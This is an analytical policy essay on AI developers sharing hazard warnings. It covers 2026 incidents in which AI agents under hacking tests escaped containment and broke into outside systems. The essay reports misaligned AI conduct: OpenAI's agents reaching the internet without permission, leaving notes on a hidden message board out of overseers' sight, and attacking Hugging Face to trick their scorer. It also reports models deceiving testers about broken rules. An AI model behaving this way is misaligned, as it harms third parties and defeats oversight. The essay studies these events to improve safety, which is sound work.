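Babcock & Wilcox had designed both reactors. In 1979 the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, chaired by John Kemeny, established that the company's engineers had known of the danger. In November 1977 Joseph Kelly, who had looked into the Davis-Besse event, proposed telling operators at the company's other plants not to stop the emergency pumps too soon. A colleague disagreed. On 9 February 1978 Bert Dunn, who managed the company's analysis of emergency cooling, made the case more forcefully, warning that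 the same mistake at full power could have uncovered the core and damaged the fuel.

Other staff worried that leaving the pumps on might fill the system completely with water and cause a different problem. In August 1978 a manager asked another department to settle the question. That department had not done so by the day of the accident, 412 days after Dunn's memo.

People outside the company also knew about parts of the problem. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had investigated Davis-Besse but hadn't warned other plants about the operators' mistake. One of its inspectors, James Creswell, had pursued his concerns about the plant for over a year, but two of the commissioners heard him out only days before the accident. Carlyle Michelson, an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, had independently worked out that the pressuriser level could mislead operators and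 had sent his analysis to Babcock & Wilcox. By the Kemeny commission's count, relief valves had stuck open nine times at the company's plants before Three Mile Island, and the company had not told its customers.

A warning would probably have prevented the accident. The commission concluded that the event would have been relatively insignificant if the operators had kept the emergency cooling on through the early stages, and Dunn had wanted them to have that instruction. But they might not have remembered it under pressure. The commission found serious faults in their training and in the control room. A light there showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators took it to mean the valve had closed.

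Three Mile Island is strong evidence that a lesson from one plant can fail to reach others, but it doesn't show rivals hiding information from each other. Dunn's warning stalled inside one company, which had good commercial reasons to protect its customers' reactors. The plants also already had a common regulator. They lacked an organisation responsible for noticing a warning at one plant and making sure the others acted on it. After the accident, the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations partly to do that.

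### The AI incidents of 2026

In most of the 2026 cases, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks using software tools) entered outside computer systems while developers were testing the agents' hacking skills. Several cases involved Irregular, a security company with offices in Israel and the United States that runs such tests for developers. The table gives the dates. If only the month of an event is known, the table shows the delay as a range, counted from the last and first days of that month.

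| Case | Event | Developer's discovery | Notice to victim or government | Public disclosure | Days from event to notice | Days from event to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July, with earlier signs from late May | 20 July | 21 July | 9 | 10 |
| Australian Medicare portal | June | Unclear | September | Unclear | 63–121 | Unclear |
| Anthropic's three incidents in Irregular's tests | From April | 23–24 July | 27 July | 30 July | 88–117 | 91–120 |
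| OpenAI's incidents in Irregular's tests | May | By late July | Unclear | By 7 August | Unclear | At most 98 |
| Meta's incident in Irregular's tests | May | By late July | Unclear | By 7 August | Unclear | At most 98 |
| Google's three incidents in Irregular's tests | May | By late July | By 18 September | 18 September | At most 140 | 110–140 |

Some of the dates are more reliable than others. OpenAI and Anthropic published their own timelines. The May dates for OpenAI and Meta come from *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026), which places all the incidents in Irregular's tests in May, although Anthropic traces its earliest incident to April. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) had named OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta by 7 August.

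A long delay can come from slow detection or slow reporting. Anthropic took about three months to find its incidents, but within three days of identifying all of them it had told the organisations it could reach. The Australian government did not hear about an event on its own portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, for at least nine weeks. If the developer knew in June, its silence left the Australian authorities unable to check for damage over the summer. If it noticed only in September, poor monitoring caused the delay, and a duty to report would not have shortened it.

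### Who knew about OpenAI's agents

OpenAI's agents escaped from a hacking test called ExploitGym through flaws in Artifactory, a program that supplied them with software. They then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other companies and researchers. The timeline in OpenAI's August technical report on the incident shows that several groups of staff saw signs of trouble beforehand.

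By 26 May, 46 days before the break-in began, agents had reached the internet without permission. Around that time an internal team saw this and also saw an agent using an improvised message board, where agents that should have been isolated left notes for each other. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found the message board, but the people on call advised that the run didn't need to be stopped.

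Artifactory then crashed late on 4 July, under heavy use by the agents. The next day staff found that somebody or something had gained administrator control of it. They took Artifactory offline, revoked the agents' passwords and rebuilt the program. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents still didn't know about the message board or understand why it mattered. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July, four days before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

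Press accounts differ on what OpenAI knew, partly because "OpenAI" can mean different people. Metz and Stone's *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* reports that the company knew in late May that its models were getting onto the internet. Forlini's (2026) *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* reports that it learned of the Hugging Face breach only a week after it happened. Both can be true, because some employees knew that agents were escaping when the company didn't yet know whom the agents had attacked. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* overstates the company's ignorance when it describes two months in which nobody realised what the agents were doing.

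OpenAI shared one warning outside the company before the attack. On 6 July it told JFrog, the maker of Artifactory, about the flaw that had given the agents administrator control. The disclosure was prompt and proper, but it didn't prevent the attack, because the agents got out two days later through a different flaw that nobody had known about.

A warning to Hugging Face in May or June might have helped a little. On 26 May, agents used login tokens that six Hugging Face users had accidentally left public, and in July they used more credentials of the same kind. Once warned, Hugging Face could have searched for exposed credentials and revoked them. However, OpenAI has found no evidence connecting the May activity to the July breach, and it is unclear from its report whether anyone at the company noticed the tokens in May. Stopping the tests would have been more reliable, and OpenAI could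 have done that without telling anyone.

Poor communication between the companies did more harm after the attack. On 16 July Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI system had attacked it, but did not know whose it was. Hugging Face had brought in the FBI by the time the two companies made the connection, according to The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its data. Three days later OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials it had found in an internal investigation, and Hugging Face replied that it had already done so. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* recounts that OpenAI realised from this reply that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

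Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. If it already had that name on 17 July, comparing records that day could have exposed the connection three days earlier. The attack on Hugging Face was over by then, but on 19 July agents in the same kind of test broke much further into OpenAI's own cloud systems and read 956 stored secrets. With an earlier exchange, OpenAI might have halted the tests before 19 July, so the harm most plausibly preventable was to OpenAI itself.

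Outside investigators can confirm only part of this history. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work and more than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board. About 1,200 agents had used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into passing them.

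Those findings concern the agents, and the question here is what the staff knew. OpenAI limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July, which excluded the warning signs in May, and also left out its own handling of the incident. Almost all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. Wijk and colleagues had not seen OpenAI's report before it came out and did not check its claims. The account of who knew what therefore comes almost entirely from OpenAI. Much of it is embarrassing to the company, which makes it more believable, but outsiders can't tell whether it is complete.

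### How one disclosure uncovered other incidents

The best evidence from 2026 that sharing helps is Anthropic's response to OpenAI's public disclosure on 21 July. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the disclosure prompted the company to search the records of its own hacking tests. It began the search on 23 July, stopped all such tests the same day, and had identified three incidents by 24 July. They involved 6 of the 141,006 test runs it reviewed, or about one in 23,500.

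Anthropic had held the evidence for up to three months before OpenAI's announcement gave it a reason to look. OpenAI's agents had exploited an unknown software flaw, while Anthropic's had used an internet connection that should not have been there. The pooling calculation in the previous section assumed that developers' systems fail in similar ways, but in this case the general lesson that agents in a supposedly sealed test might be reaching the internet was enough to prompt Anthropic to check.

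In the most serious case, a Claude model had obtained passwords and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had noticed the intrusion. Without the review, they might not have known to change their passwords or fix the weaknesses.

If OpenAI had told other developers what its staff saw in late May, Anthropic might have started looking as much as 58 days earlier. The warning would have come too late to prevent the incidents in April and most or all of Google's in May. It could have prevented any of Anthropic's that happened later, but Anthropic doesn't give dates for all three. A more certain benefit is that some victims could have learned of the break-ins weeks earlier. This assumes the OpenAI team recognised what it had seen as a danger worth sharing. Its colleagues' decision in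 June to let the tests continue suggests it may not have.

### One contractor and four developers

Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google all had incidents in tests that Irregular ran. On 18 September Irregular confirmed that the four developers' breaches were part of the same issue, according to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*. The developers' accounts support this, as Anthropic and Google both described a test in which the fictional target shared its name with a real company and the model mistakenly had internet access.

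Accounts differ on how the mistake arose. Irregular told the Wall Street Journal that the internet access was unintentional. But an anonymous source in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) says that such tests typically did have internet access, and that Irregular and the developers had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. Inspecting the network would have revealed an accidental connection, but if the two sides disagreed about the test itself, they also needed a clear written agreement.

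No published account shows one developer privately warning another. Information spread instead through OpenAI's public announcement, which reached Anthropic, and through Irregular, which Anthropic told about its findings on 27 July. Irregular says it notified the relevant developers in late July, so it probably passed on news of the problem within days, though it was also doing its own investigation. On 30 July Anthropic publicly urged other developers to review their tests.

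Anyone giving an earlier warning would have needed to know about the problem earlier, and Anthropic says that neither it nor Irregular knew about the internet connection until the July review. The most important uncertainty is when Google's staff found out. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Google's model stopped in all three cases after identifying the systems it had entered as those of real companies, and that Google argued it had no need to make an announcement because its safety checks had worked. If Google's staff noticed the intrusions in May, telling Irregular could have closed the connection about two months earlier and might have spared other companies. Google had nothing to pass on if its staff learned of the intrusions only from Irregular in late July.

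Google said it had told the three companies and notified authorities, but it gave no dates. It confirmed the incidents publicly only after the Wall Street Journal reported them, about seven weeks after Irregular's notice. That silence probably caused little further harm. Sabin reports that Irregular had fixed all the problems it knew of weeks earlier, and anyone else running such tests could already have learned the main lesson from Anthropic.

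The staggered announcements distorted the public's understanding. Constantin argues that four companies separately losing control of four models would be evidence about what models can do, while one badly configured test environment is a problem of managing a supplier. For weeks the public had reason to count one fault as several independent ones. Someone estimating how often agents break out would have overcounted that fault and missed Google's cases.

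According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, OpenAI said that neither its incidents with Irregular nor those in testing by Britain's AI Security Institute were connected to the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic reported a fourth hacking incident in September.

### Explanations that don't depend on separation

Weak containment explains much of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had given many agents the same Artifactory password, and it had switched off its product safeguards during the tests to measure what its models could do. OpenAI says those safeguards would have recognised the agents' behaviour as unsafe. Anthropic had switched off its product safeguards for the same reason, and says they would have blocked what its models did. Both companies already had ways to catch the problem and did not need to learn them from a rival.

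Haste is another possible cause. According to a Reuters report relayed by The Decoder, four people familiar with OpenAI's training procedures said that the company often ran several evaluations at once and that staff sometimes struggled to keep up with the data. The system on which models ran during testing was not monitored by default. Competition could cause such haste, as the race models in the previous section would predict, but so could expensive computing time or impatient managers. These accounts don't show that OpenAI hurried because of a rival.

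Poor configuration is enough to explain the break-ins in the Irregular cases. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* distinguishes Anthropic's configuration failure from OpenAI's containment failure. Anthropic lists precautions that it or Irregular could have taken alone, including checking every route to the internet before a test and watching the logs during the test. A single developer with no competitors could have made the same mistake with the same contractor.

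The incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google therefore do not support the claim that separation causes accidents, unless it emerges that one of the companies knew about the fault before late July. The Hugging Face attack supports a narrower claim about separation inside a company, since the staff who saw the warning signs and the leaders who could have acted on them did not have the same understanding of the situation. Separation between companies mattered more after the attack, when it delayed OpenAI's discovery of its own role. Whether the Medicare case supports the claim depends on when the developer found out.

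The known cases are probably biased, though, because a danger that one company noticed and kept to itself would not be among them. A newspaper made Google's incidents public, and most of what outsiders know about the warning signs at OpenAI comes from a report that the company chose to publish. Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the FRONTIER Act, told the reporters behind The Indian Express article that he believed the Hugging Face attack was unprecedented but could not be sure, because reporting such incidents was "still voluntary".

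## Sharing hazard information between developers

A developer that finds a danger in its own systems can warn its rivals even if no law requires it. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), slides for a workshop at the US standards agency, distinguishes such sharing from incident reporting. Sharing is continuous, goes in several directions and aims at learning and prevention, while an incident report is a formal notice to a public authority.

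A warning helps only if it reaches a company with the same weakness, in time, and with enough detail to act on. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) lists possible responses, such as changing safety levels or preparing an emergency plan. A recipient can also do nothing, and under present arrangements the public would not find out.

### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The Frontier Model Forum runs the main channel for sharing hazard information between developers. Its six members in June 2026 were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 it announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information voluntarily. The announcement, *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, limits the sharing to member firms and to major risks to national security and public safety. It sets out three categories of information.

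| Category | What it covers | The forum's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Flaws that compromise a frontier model's safety, security or intended function | Jailbreaks (inputs that get around a model's safeguards), poisoned training data |
| Threats | Attempts to get into a frontier model without permission or to manipulate it | Possible attackers, their methods, technical traces of an attack |
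| Capabilities of concern | Abilities that could cause large-scale harm | Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; hacking; acting autonomously |

These categories suit attacks on models better than accidents caused by models. An OpenAI employee who saw agents escape in May 2026 could have reported it as a capability of concern, but would have had to work out that this category applied. A badly configured network at a shared contractor doesn't clearly fit any of the categories. A fourth category for accidents and near misses would make it clear where to report such events. All four developers with incidents in Irregular's tests were forum members, but there is no public sign that they used the forum's channel.

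In the third category, a company that warns of what its new model can do also reveals how advanced the model is. The company can reveal less by describing the danger and the precaution without giving test scores or a release date.

In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum reported on the agreement's first year in its *Progress Update*. It said that members had shared improved safety protocols, security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks, and that this had helped them make their models safer. They had also used the agreement to write guidance and build test datasets for biology and computer security requests that could have a legitimate or harmful purpose.

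The forum has not published the agreement's full text, any means of enforcing it, or the number of warnings members have sent, so it is hard to tell how well the agreement works. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), part of an outside assessment of AI companies, had already described the details of implementation and use as unclear. The forum could clarify much of this without revealing secrets by publishing the number of warnings in each category, the typical delay before sending, and the share of recipients who reported a fix.

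Press reports in 2026 also described American developers exchanging information about distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A company that wants to copy a rival's model cheaply can send it large numbers of questions and train on the answers. Developers have a commercial reason to help each other spot this, because their models are the ones being copied and the copiers are usually outside the group. The exchange shows that rivals can cooperate quickly when they all benefit, but it doesn't show that a company would share an embarrassing failure of its own.

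Developers may also share hazard information through other channels. In September, OpenAI's head of policy, Chris Lehane, told reporters that the company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, according to InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026). He gave no details, so it is unclear whether this work includes warning each other about hazards.

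### From discovery to fix

A company's own testers, its monitoring software or an outside researcher can be the first to detect a hazard. The company then has to choose between warning other developers at once and waiting until it can reproduce the problem. Waiting spares recipients from investigating flukes, but it also keeps companies from pooling their odd results, so there is a good case for sharing early observations, clearly labeled with their uncertainty.

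Someone must next decide whether the finding qualifies, and people can reasonably disagree about how serious a flaw is. AI models' ratings can also differ. Infosecurity Magazine's *Three AI Models Agree on Just One of 121 Potential Code Flaws* describes a test in which the security firm Echo had three models search the same open-source code. One model rated one of the flaws critical, another rated it high, and the third treated it as documented behaviour. Echo's automated check rated it low.

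A developer can leave this decision to senior staff and lawyers, who will filter out trivial warnings and protect the company's secrets. Or it can list triggers in advance, such as an agent leaving its test environment. Triggers cause more false alarms, but they don't depend on the judgement of a busy team that wants its test to continue. Such a trigger would have covered what OpenAI's staff saw in May and June.

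The sender then removes trade secrets, which would help a rival compete, and dangerous details, which would help an attacker. Removing too much can make the warning useless, as the uranium limits at Oak Ridge might have been without Feynman's explanation.

Sometimes recipients need little information to act on a warning. In December 2026 the US National Security Agency said that leading AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some encryption in current use. ABC News' *Tech firms back US call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026) quotes Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, as saying, "Yes, we were briefed on something." He said he could not yet give all the details. Organisations could still act, because the advice was to adopt existing encryption standards. Eight companies supported that advice in OpenAI's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum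 cryptography*.

Anthropic published more about some of its own findings that week. It showed outside experts drafts of its papers on the mathematics of encryption before releasing them, according to ETV Bharat's *US Tech Giants Back Government Push For Quantum-Safe Security* (2026). One paper describes a theoretical attack on problems behind two of the new standards. Anthropic said the attack was faster than known methods only for keys much larger than people use, so the risk in publishing it was small.

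Jailbreaks usually need a different approach, because no ready-made replacement exists and engineers need an example that reproduces the failure. The sender can give every recipient a short description of the problem and share the working example only with named engineers who ask for it. The sender can also replace the dangerous request in the example with a harmless one that the model is supposed to refuse.

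Choosing whom to warn involves a similar trade-off. Warning every company that might have the flaw protects more people than warning a few trusted ones, but it also makes a leak more likely. The most useful recipient may be a shared contractor such as Irregular or a possible victim such as Hugging Face, rather than another developer.

A company can warn other developers directly or through a body such as the forum. Direct warnings are faster and make it easy to answer questions. An intermediary can remove the sender's name, which makes it easier to admit a mistake. The forum also says its legal arrangements protect members' intellectual property and keep the exchange within competition law, which the next section discusses.

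Recipients then have to test their own systems and decide whether to add a filter, retrain the model or withdraw it. The sender can encourage them to act by setting a date for publishing the problem, as software researchers often do. A deadline works well for a flaw that engineers can fix with a few lines of code, but it is riskier for a jailbreak with no complete fix, because publication would help attackers exploit a model that is still vulnerable.

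Finally, each recipient should confirm whether it had the flaw and has fixed it. Lawyers may object to putting this in writing. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, points out that a company that releases a model after a documented warning has created a record that it knew of the risk, and quotes Elon Musk as saying that "the liability in that case would be enormous". That may make companies reluctant to receive warnings, but it also gives those that receive them a strong reason to act. As a compromise, recipients could confirm only to the intermediary, which would then publish totals.

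### An invented example

Suppose four laboratories, Alder, Birch, Cedar and Dogwood, sell access to AI models. All but Dogwood belong to the forum. Alder's testers discover that a long document with a certain layout bypasses its model's safeguards against helping with biological weapons. The other laboratories train their models in much the same way, so the flaw probably affects them too.

The testers reproduce the failure the next day, and Alder blocks the layout in its own product. Its safety officer classifies the finding as a vulnerability. She removes an explanation of Alder's training method, which is a trade secret, and the biological questions, which are dangerous. She keeps the layout and adds a harmless question that the model should refuse, so that recipients can check for the flaw. Alder can send this version to Birch and Cedar through the forum immediately, but it has to decide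 what to do about Dogwood.

In this example, attackers have a 2% chance each day of discovering the flaw on their own, and a laboratory needs ten days to fix it after a warning. A laboratory warned immediately has a 1 − 0.98^10, or 18%, chance of still being vulnerable when attackers discover the flaw. If Alder waits 30 days before telling Dogwood, Dogwood is vulnerable for 40 days and its chance rises to 55%. Telling Dogwood is also risky, because it might leak the warning. The table assumes that any leak happens immediately, before anyone has fixed the flaw.

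| Alder's choice | Chance for Birch and for Cedar | Chance for Dogwood | Expected number of laboratories exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn members now and Dogwood after 30 days | 18% | 55% | 0.92 |
| Warn all three now, with no leak | 18% | 18% | 0.55 |
| Warn all three now, with a 5% chance of a leak | 22% | 22% | 0.67 |

Under these assumptions, Alder should warn Dogwood at once unless doing so adds more than about a 15% chance of a leak. The result changes if Dogwood is likely to ignore the warning, because Alder would then risk a leak for nothing. Alder could start by sending the layout and the harmless question, and offer more once Dogwood confirms it is working on a fix.

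Dogwood has not signed the forum's agreement, so Alder would need another secure contact and perhaps a separate confidentiality contract. Both take time, so it would be better to arrange them before anyone finds a flaw. In February the forum said it intended to try sharing with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers. If Dogwood publishes its models' weights, a fix will not reach the copies people have already downloaded, so Alder should also warn the companies that host those copies and wait longer before publishing details of the flaw.

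### Testing each other's models

Alder only suspected that its rivals had the same flaw. It could have found out by testing their models, but a company that sends a rival's chatbot questions about biological weapons might have its account closed. Cross-testing, in which developers agree to test each other's models, removes that obstacle. It can also find flaws that a company's own tests miss.

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on models the other had already released, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed, and both published their results that August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini.

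The tests found different weaknesses in each company's models. According to Mint, Anthropic's models were more likely to deceive testers by denying that they had broken a rule, and OpenAI's were more likely to help with requests that could cause real harm. But models from the same company also differed. Anthropic found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than o3 to cooperate with simulated misuse. In one of OpenAI's tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions, whereas o3 and o4-mini answered more of them and made more mistakes. These comparisons are rough because each company had built its tests around its own models.

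In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic discussed making their arrangement to stress-test each other's models legally binding. Each would have had access to the other's commercial models through an API, an interface that lets one program use another, and would have promised not to keep the other's data. Wallstreetcn's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试* reports that the proposal excluded unreleased models.

OpenAI and Anthropic do not appear to have signed the deal to test each other's AI models, as none of the accounts cited here reports a signature. The Information broke the story on 21 September under the headline *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*, which does not claim that they completed the deal. SBS's *오픈AI-앤트로픽, '서로 AI 모델 검증' 협약 추진*, a Korean summary of that report, places the talks earlier in the year. It adds that a person familiar with them did not know whether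 the companies had concluded the deal before the Hugging Face attack, and that both companies declined to comment. Mint and Rai (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, and Fladgate both describe the negotiations as still under way. Ehsan, writing for an investment website, repeats a claim that the companies abandoned the deal for unknown reasons.

Ehsan suggests several obstacles, though he has no direct evidence that any of them stopped the deal. A tester learns where a rival's model is weak, which is commercially valuable. It also receives many of the model's answers, which it could use for distillation. The promise not to keep data was presumably meant to address this, but would be hard to check.

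Echo's comparison offers some indirect support for cross-testing. Its three models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu, together identified 121 distinct potential flaws in the code, but only one appeared in all three models' results. If developers' safety tests differ as much as their models do, a second company's tests could reveal a lot that the first company's missed. But each model ran only once, the flaws were in ordinary software, and nobody had confirmed most of them.

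Excluding unreleased models was also a serious gap, since it left out the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face. Musk proposed in September that rival laboratories review each other's models before release. These reviews would give developers time to fix flaws before they reached customers, but would require developers to show competitors their newest work.

### What cybersecurity sharing bodies achieved

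Companies in other industries have shared warnings about computer attacks for decades. In the United States, many do so through information sharing and analysis centres, which grew out of a presidential directive of 1998. The banking and electricity industries each have one. Members send in signs of an attack, such as an address the attacker is using, and the centre's staff check the information and pass it on, often without naming the company that supplied it.

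The evidence on whether such sharing works is mixed. *Helping Hands* (Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues, 2022) studied a volunteer group of more than 4,000 people that formed to share information about online attacks during the COVID-19 pandemic. Most of the malicious web addresses on its list came from existing industry sources, and other security services already knew 58% of them when the group listed them. The group added more in its specialty, addresses related to COVID-19, of which other services already knew only 25%.

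A US government programme for automatically exchanging signs of attacks did worse. In 2024 the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported that the amount of information shared through it had fallen by 93% between 2020 and 2022, partly because a major contributor had stopped taking part. A forum with six members could be even more vulnerable to losing one contributor.

Neither case measures how many attacks the sharing prevented, which is the result that matters most. But they suggest that the number of warnings is a poor measure of success by itself. A better measure is how often a recipient learned something new from a warning and fixed a problem because of it. AI developers may also find warnings harder to use than banks do, because blocking a web address takes minutes and correcting a model's behaviour can take much longer.

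When a small group keeps a hazard secret for months while it prepares fixes, everyone else can be left unprepared. This happened with the chip flaws known as Spectre and Meltdown. Google researchers told chip makers about the flaws in June 2017, and the companies planned to announce them on 9 January 2018, but the news got out six days early. Large technology companies had been preparing fixes for months, but some smaller cloud providers and the US government's computer emergency team had heard nothing.

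### How sharing fails, and how to tell

The simplest way for a channel to fail is that nobody uses it. This is also the hardest failure to see from outside, because a lack of warnings might just mean that nothing has gone wrong. An evaluator can tell the two apart by checking when other members first heard of each incident that later became public. Anthropic, for example, appears to have learned about OpenAI's escaping agents from the public announcement in July. If members keep learning about each other's incidents from the news, the channel is not working.

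A company benefits from receiving warnings whether or not it sends any, and sending them takes staff time and may cause some embarrassment. Keeping records makes this kind of free riding easier to detect, because they would show a large, lasting gap between the warnings a member receives and those it sends, allowing for how many models it runs. The forum could exclude members that never contribute, but that would also leave their customers less safe. Showing each member's record to the other members would put some pressure on it to contribute without making customers less safe.

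Missing members are a problem now, because SpaceXAI, Mistral and the Chinese developers are outside the forum. A rival group, the Open Secure AI Alliance, includes some of the companies that the forum lacks. Raj's *Nvidia forms 37-member AI safety alliance with Microsoft, SpaceX, Palantir* lists Musk's SpaceX and Thinking Machines among the alliance's founding members in July 2026. Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026) reports that by October the alliance had more than 100 members, including Mistral, but not Google, Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI.

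Microsoft belongs to both groups and could pass warnings between them if the rules allowed it. But the alliance mainly develops and shares open-source security tools, which is different from confidentially telling rivals about a failure. Mark Weatherford, Nvidia's head of cybersecurity policy, acknowledged to Tech.eu that companies would always ask whether such sharing was in their own interest. A gap in membership shows most clearly when an outside company suffers a failure that members already knew how to prevent.

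The more people see a warning, the more likely it is to leak. One sign of a leak is that attackers start using a method shortly after the warning about it goes out, though they may have discovered it independently. Senders can trace a leak by giving each recipient a slightly different harmless example. If fear of leaks leads members to send only vague warnings, recipients will ask for more detail or stop replying, and members will gradually stop using the channel.

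Developers may also become reluctant to publish safety research for commercial reasons, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's study suggest. A confidential channel could help, because a company might show rivals a result it would not publish. But the channel could also give companies an excuse to publish less, leaving universities, small developers and most governments without research they need. Signs of this would be longer delays before publication, more redactions, and papers that report a flaw without the evidence for it. Members could guard against this by agreeing to make every shared warning public after a fixed period unless a named person gives a written reason for keeping it secret.

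## Keeping safety cooperation within competition law

Competition law bars rivals from making certain decisions together, such as what to charge or how much to produce. Developers can warn each other about a jailbreak with little legal risk. But if they agreed to delay their next models until safety research caught up, a court might treat them as a cartel, even if they had acted out of concern for safety.

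Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that the mere possibility of a case under antitrust law, the American name for competition law, may keep developers from working together on safety. In 2024 Anthropic asked US regulators to explain what kinds of safety cooperation they would allow.

### What the law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a US law from 1890, prohibits contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Nearly every contract restrains trade a little, so the Supreme Court has interpreted the law as forbidding only unreasonable restraints. Courts condemn some agreements "per se", meaning without examining their effects. These include agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output. Courts judge most other agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

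Whether a court applies the per se rule often decides the case. Holland & Knight, an American law firm, warns that a court could treat an agreement to slow AI development as a limit on output, and that a safety justification is unlikely to save an agreement the court condemns per se. A company that loses a private suit pays three times the damage it caused, and executives can go to prison for per se offences.

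A safety argument can fail under the rule of reason too. The National Society of Professional Engineers barred its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to shoddy and dangerous structures. The Supreme Court rejected this defence in 1978. Under the rule, defendants may argue that an agreement helps competition, but not that competition itself is harmful. Developers who defended a slowdown by citing the dangers of a race would be making much the same argument as the engineers.

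Developers would have a better chance of staying within competition law if any restriction they agreed to were a small part of a real joint project. Holland & Knight contrasts a promise to slow down together with an agreement to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable.

An American exemption would give no protection in Europe, where Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements whose object or effect is to restrict competition. The article lists limits on technical development as an example. Companies can defend an agreement by proving that it brings technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary and leaves real competition in place. A separate regulation exempts many joint research projects, but rivals qualify only if their combined market share is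 25% or less.

### From sharing a flaw to slowing down together

Sharing a vulnerability is the safest kind of cooperation under competition law, because the recipient learns about a fault and remains free to compete on everything else. The risk comes from other information the sender includes. In the previous section's invented example, Alder could safely tell Birch which document layout gets around its safeguards, but it should not add that it is postponing its next model to fix the problem.

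Sharing test methods is nearly as safe, because better tests improve everyone's products and each company still decides what to do with the results. Sharing the results is more sensitive, because rivals can use an unreleased model's score to judge how strong their next competitor will be.

Common release standards carry more risk because the companies decide together what a product must be like. Many industries do this lawfully. A minimum that any company may exceed is easier to defend than a limit that discourages companies from doing better. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler on the size of the tanks for a fluid that cleans diesel exhaust. The three had thereby avoided competing to clean exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the agreement. A standard can also shut out smaller rivals if only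 the largest companies can afford the tests.

Exchanging release dates is harder to justify. A release date has little safety value to a competitor but a lot of commercial value, because companies that know each other's plans can avoid launching at the same time. If they then did, a court might infer that they had secretly agreed to.

An agreement to slow development is the riskiest form of cooperation under competition law, because it directly limits how quickly rivals improve their products. It also tends to require the other risky exchanges, so that the companies can check on each other. An independent evaluator could check instead and report only whether each company had complied, but the agreement itself would still be open to legal challenge. Any company may lawfully slow down on its own, and rivals may lobby together for a law that slows them all.

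### What the existing tools cover

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce US antitrust law, said in a 2014 policy statement that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Warnings about jailbreaks or attempts to steal a model are similar to that kind of information. But a legal commentary on Mondaq, a website that republishes law firms' articles, points out that the statement does not necessarily settle how far developers may coordinate on capabilities, release timing or the pace of development.

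Companies can submit a specific plan to the Justice Department for a business review, and the department says whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. The FTC issues similar advisory opinions. These answers don't bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, though a judge may find them persuasive. A review can take months, so it suits a lasting arrangement, such as regular cross-testing, much better than an urgent warning.

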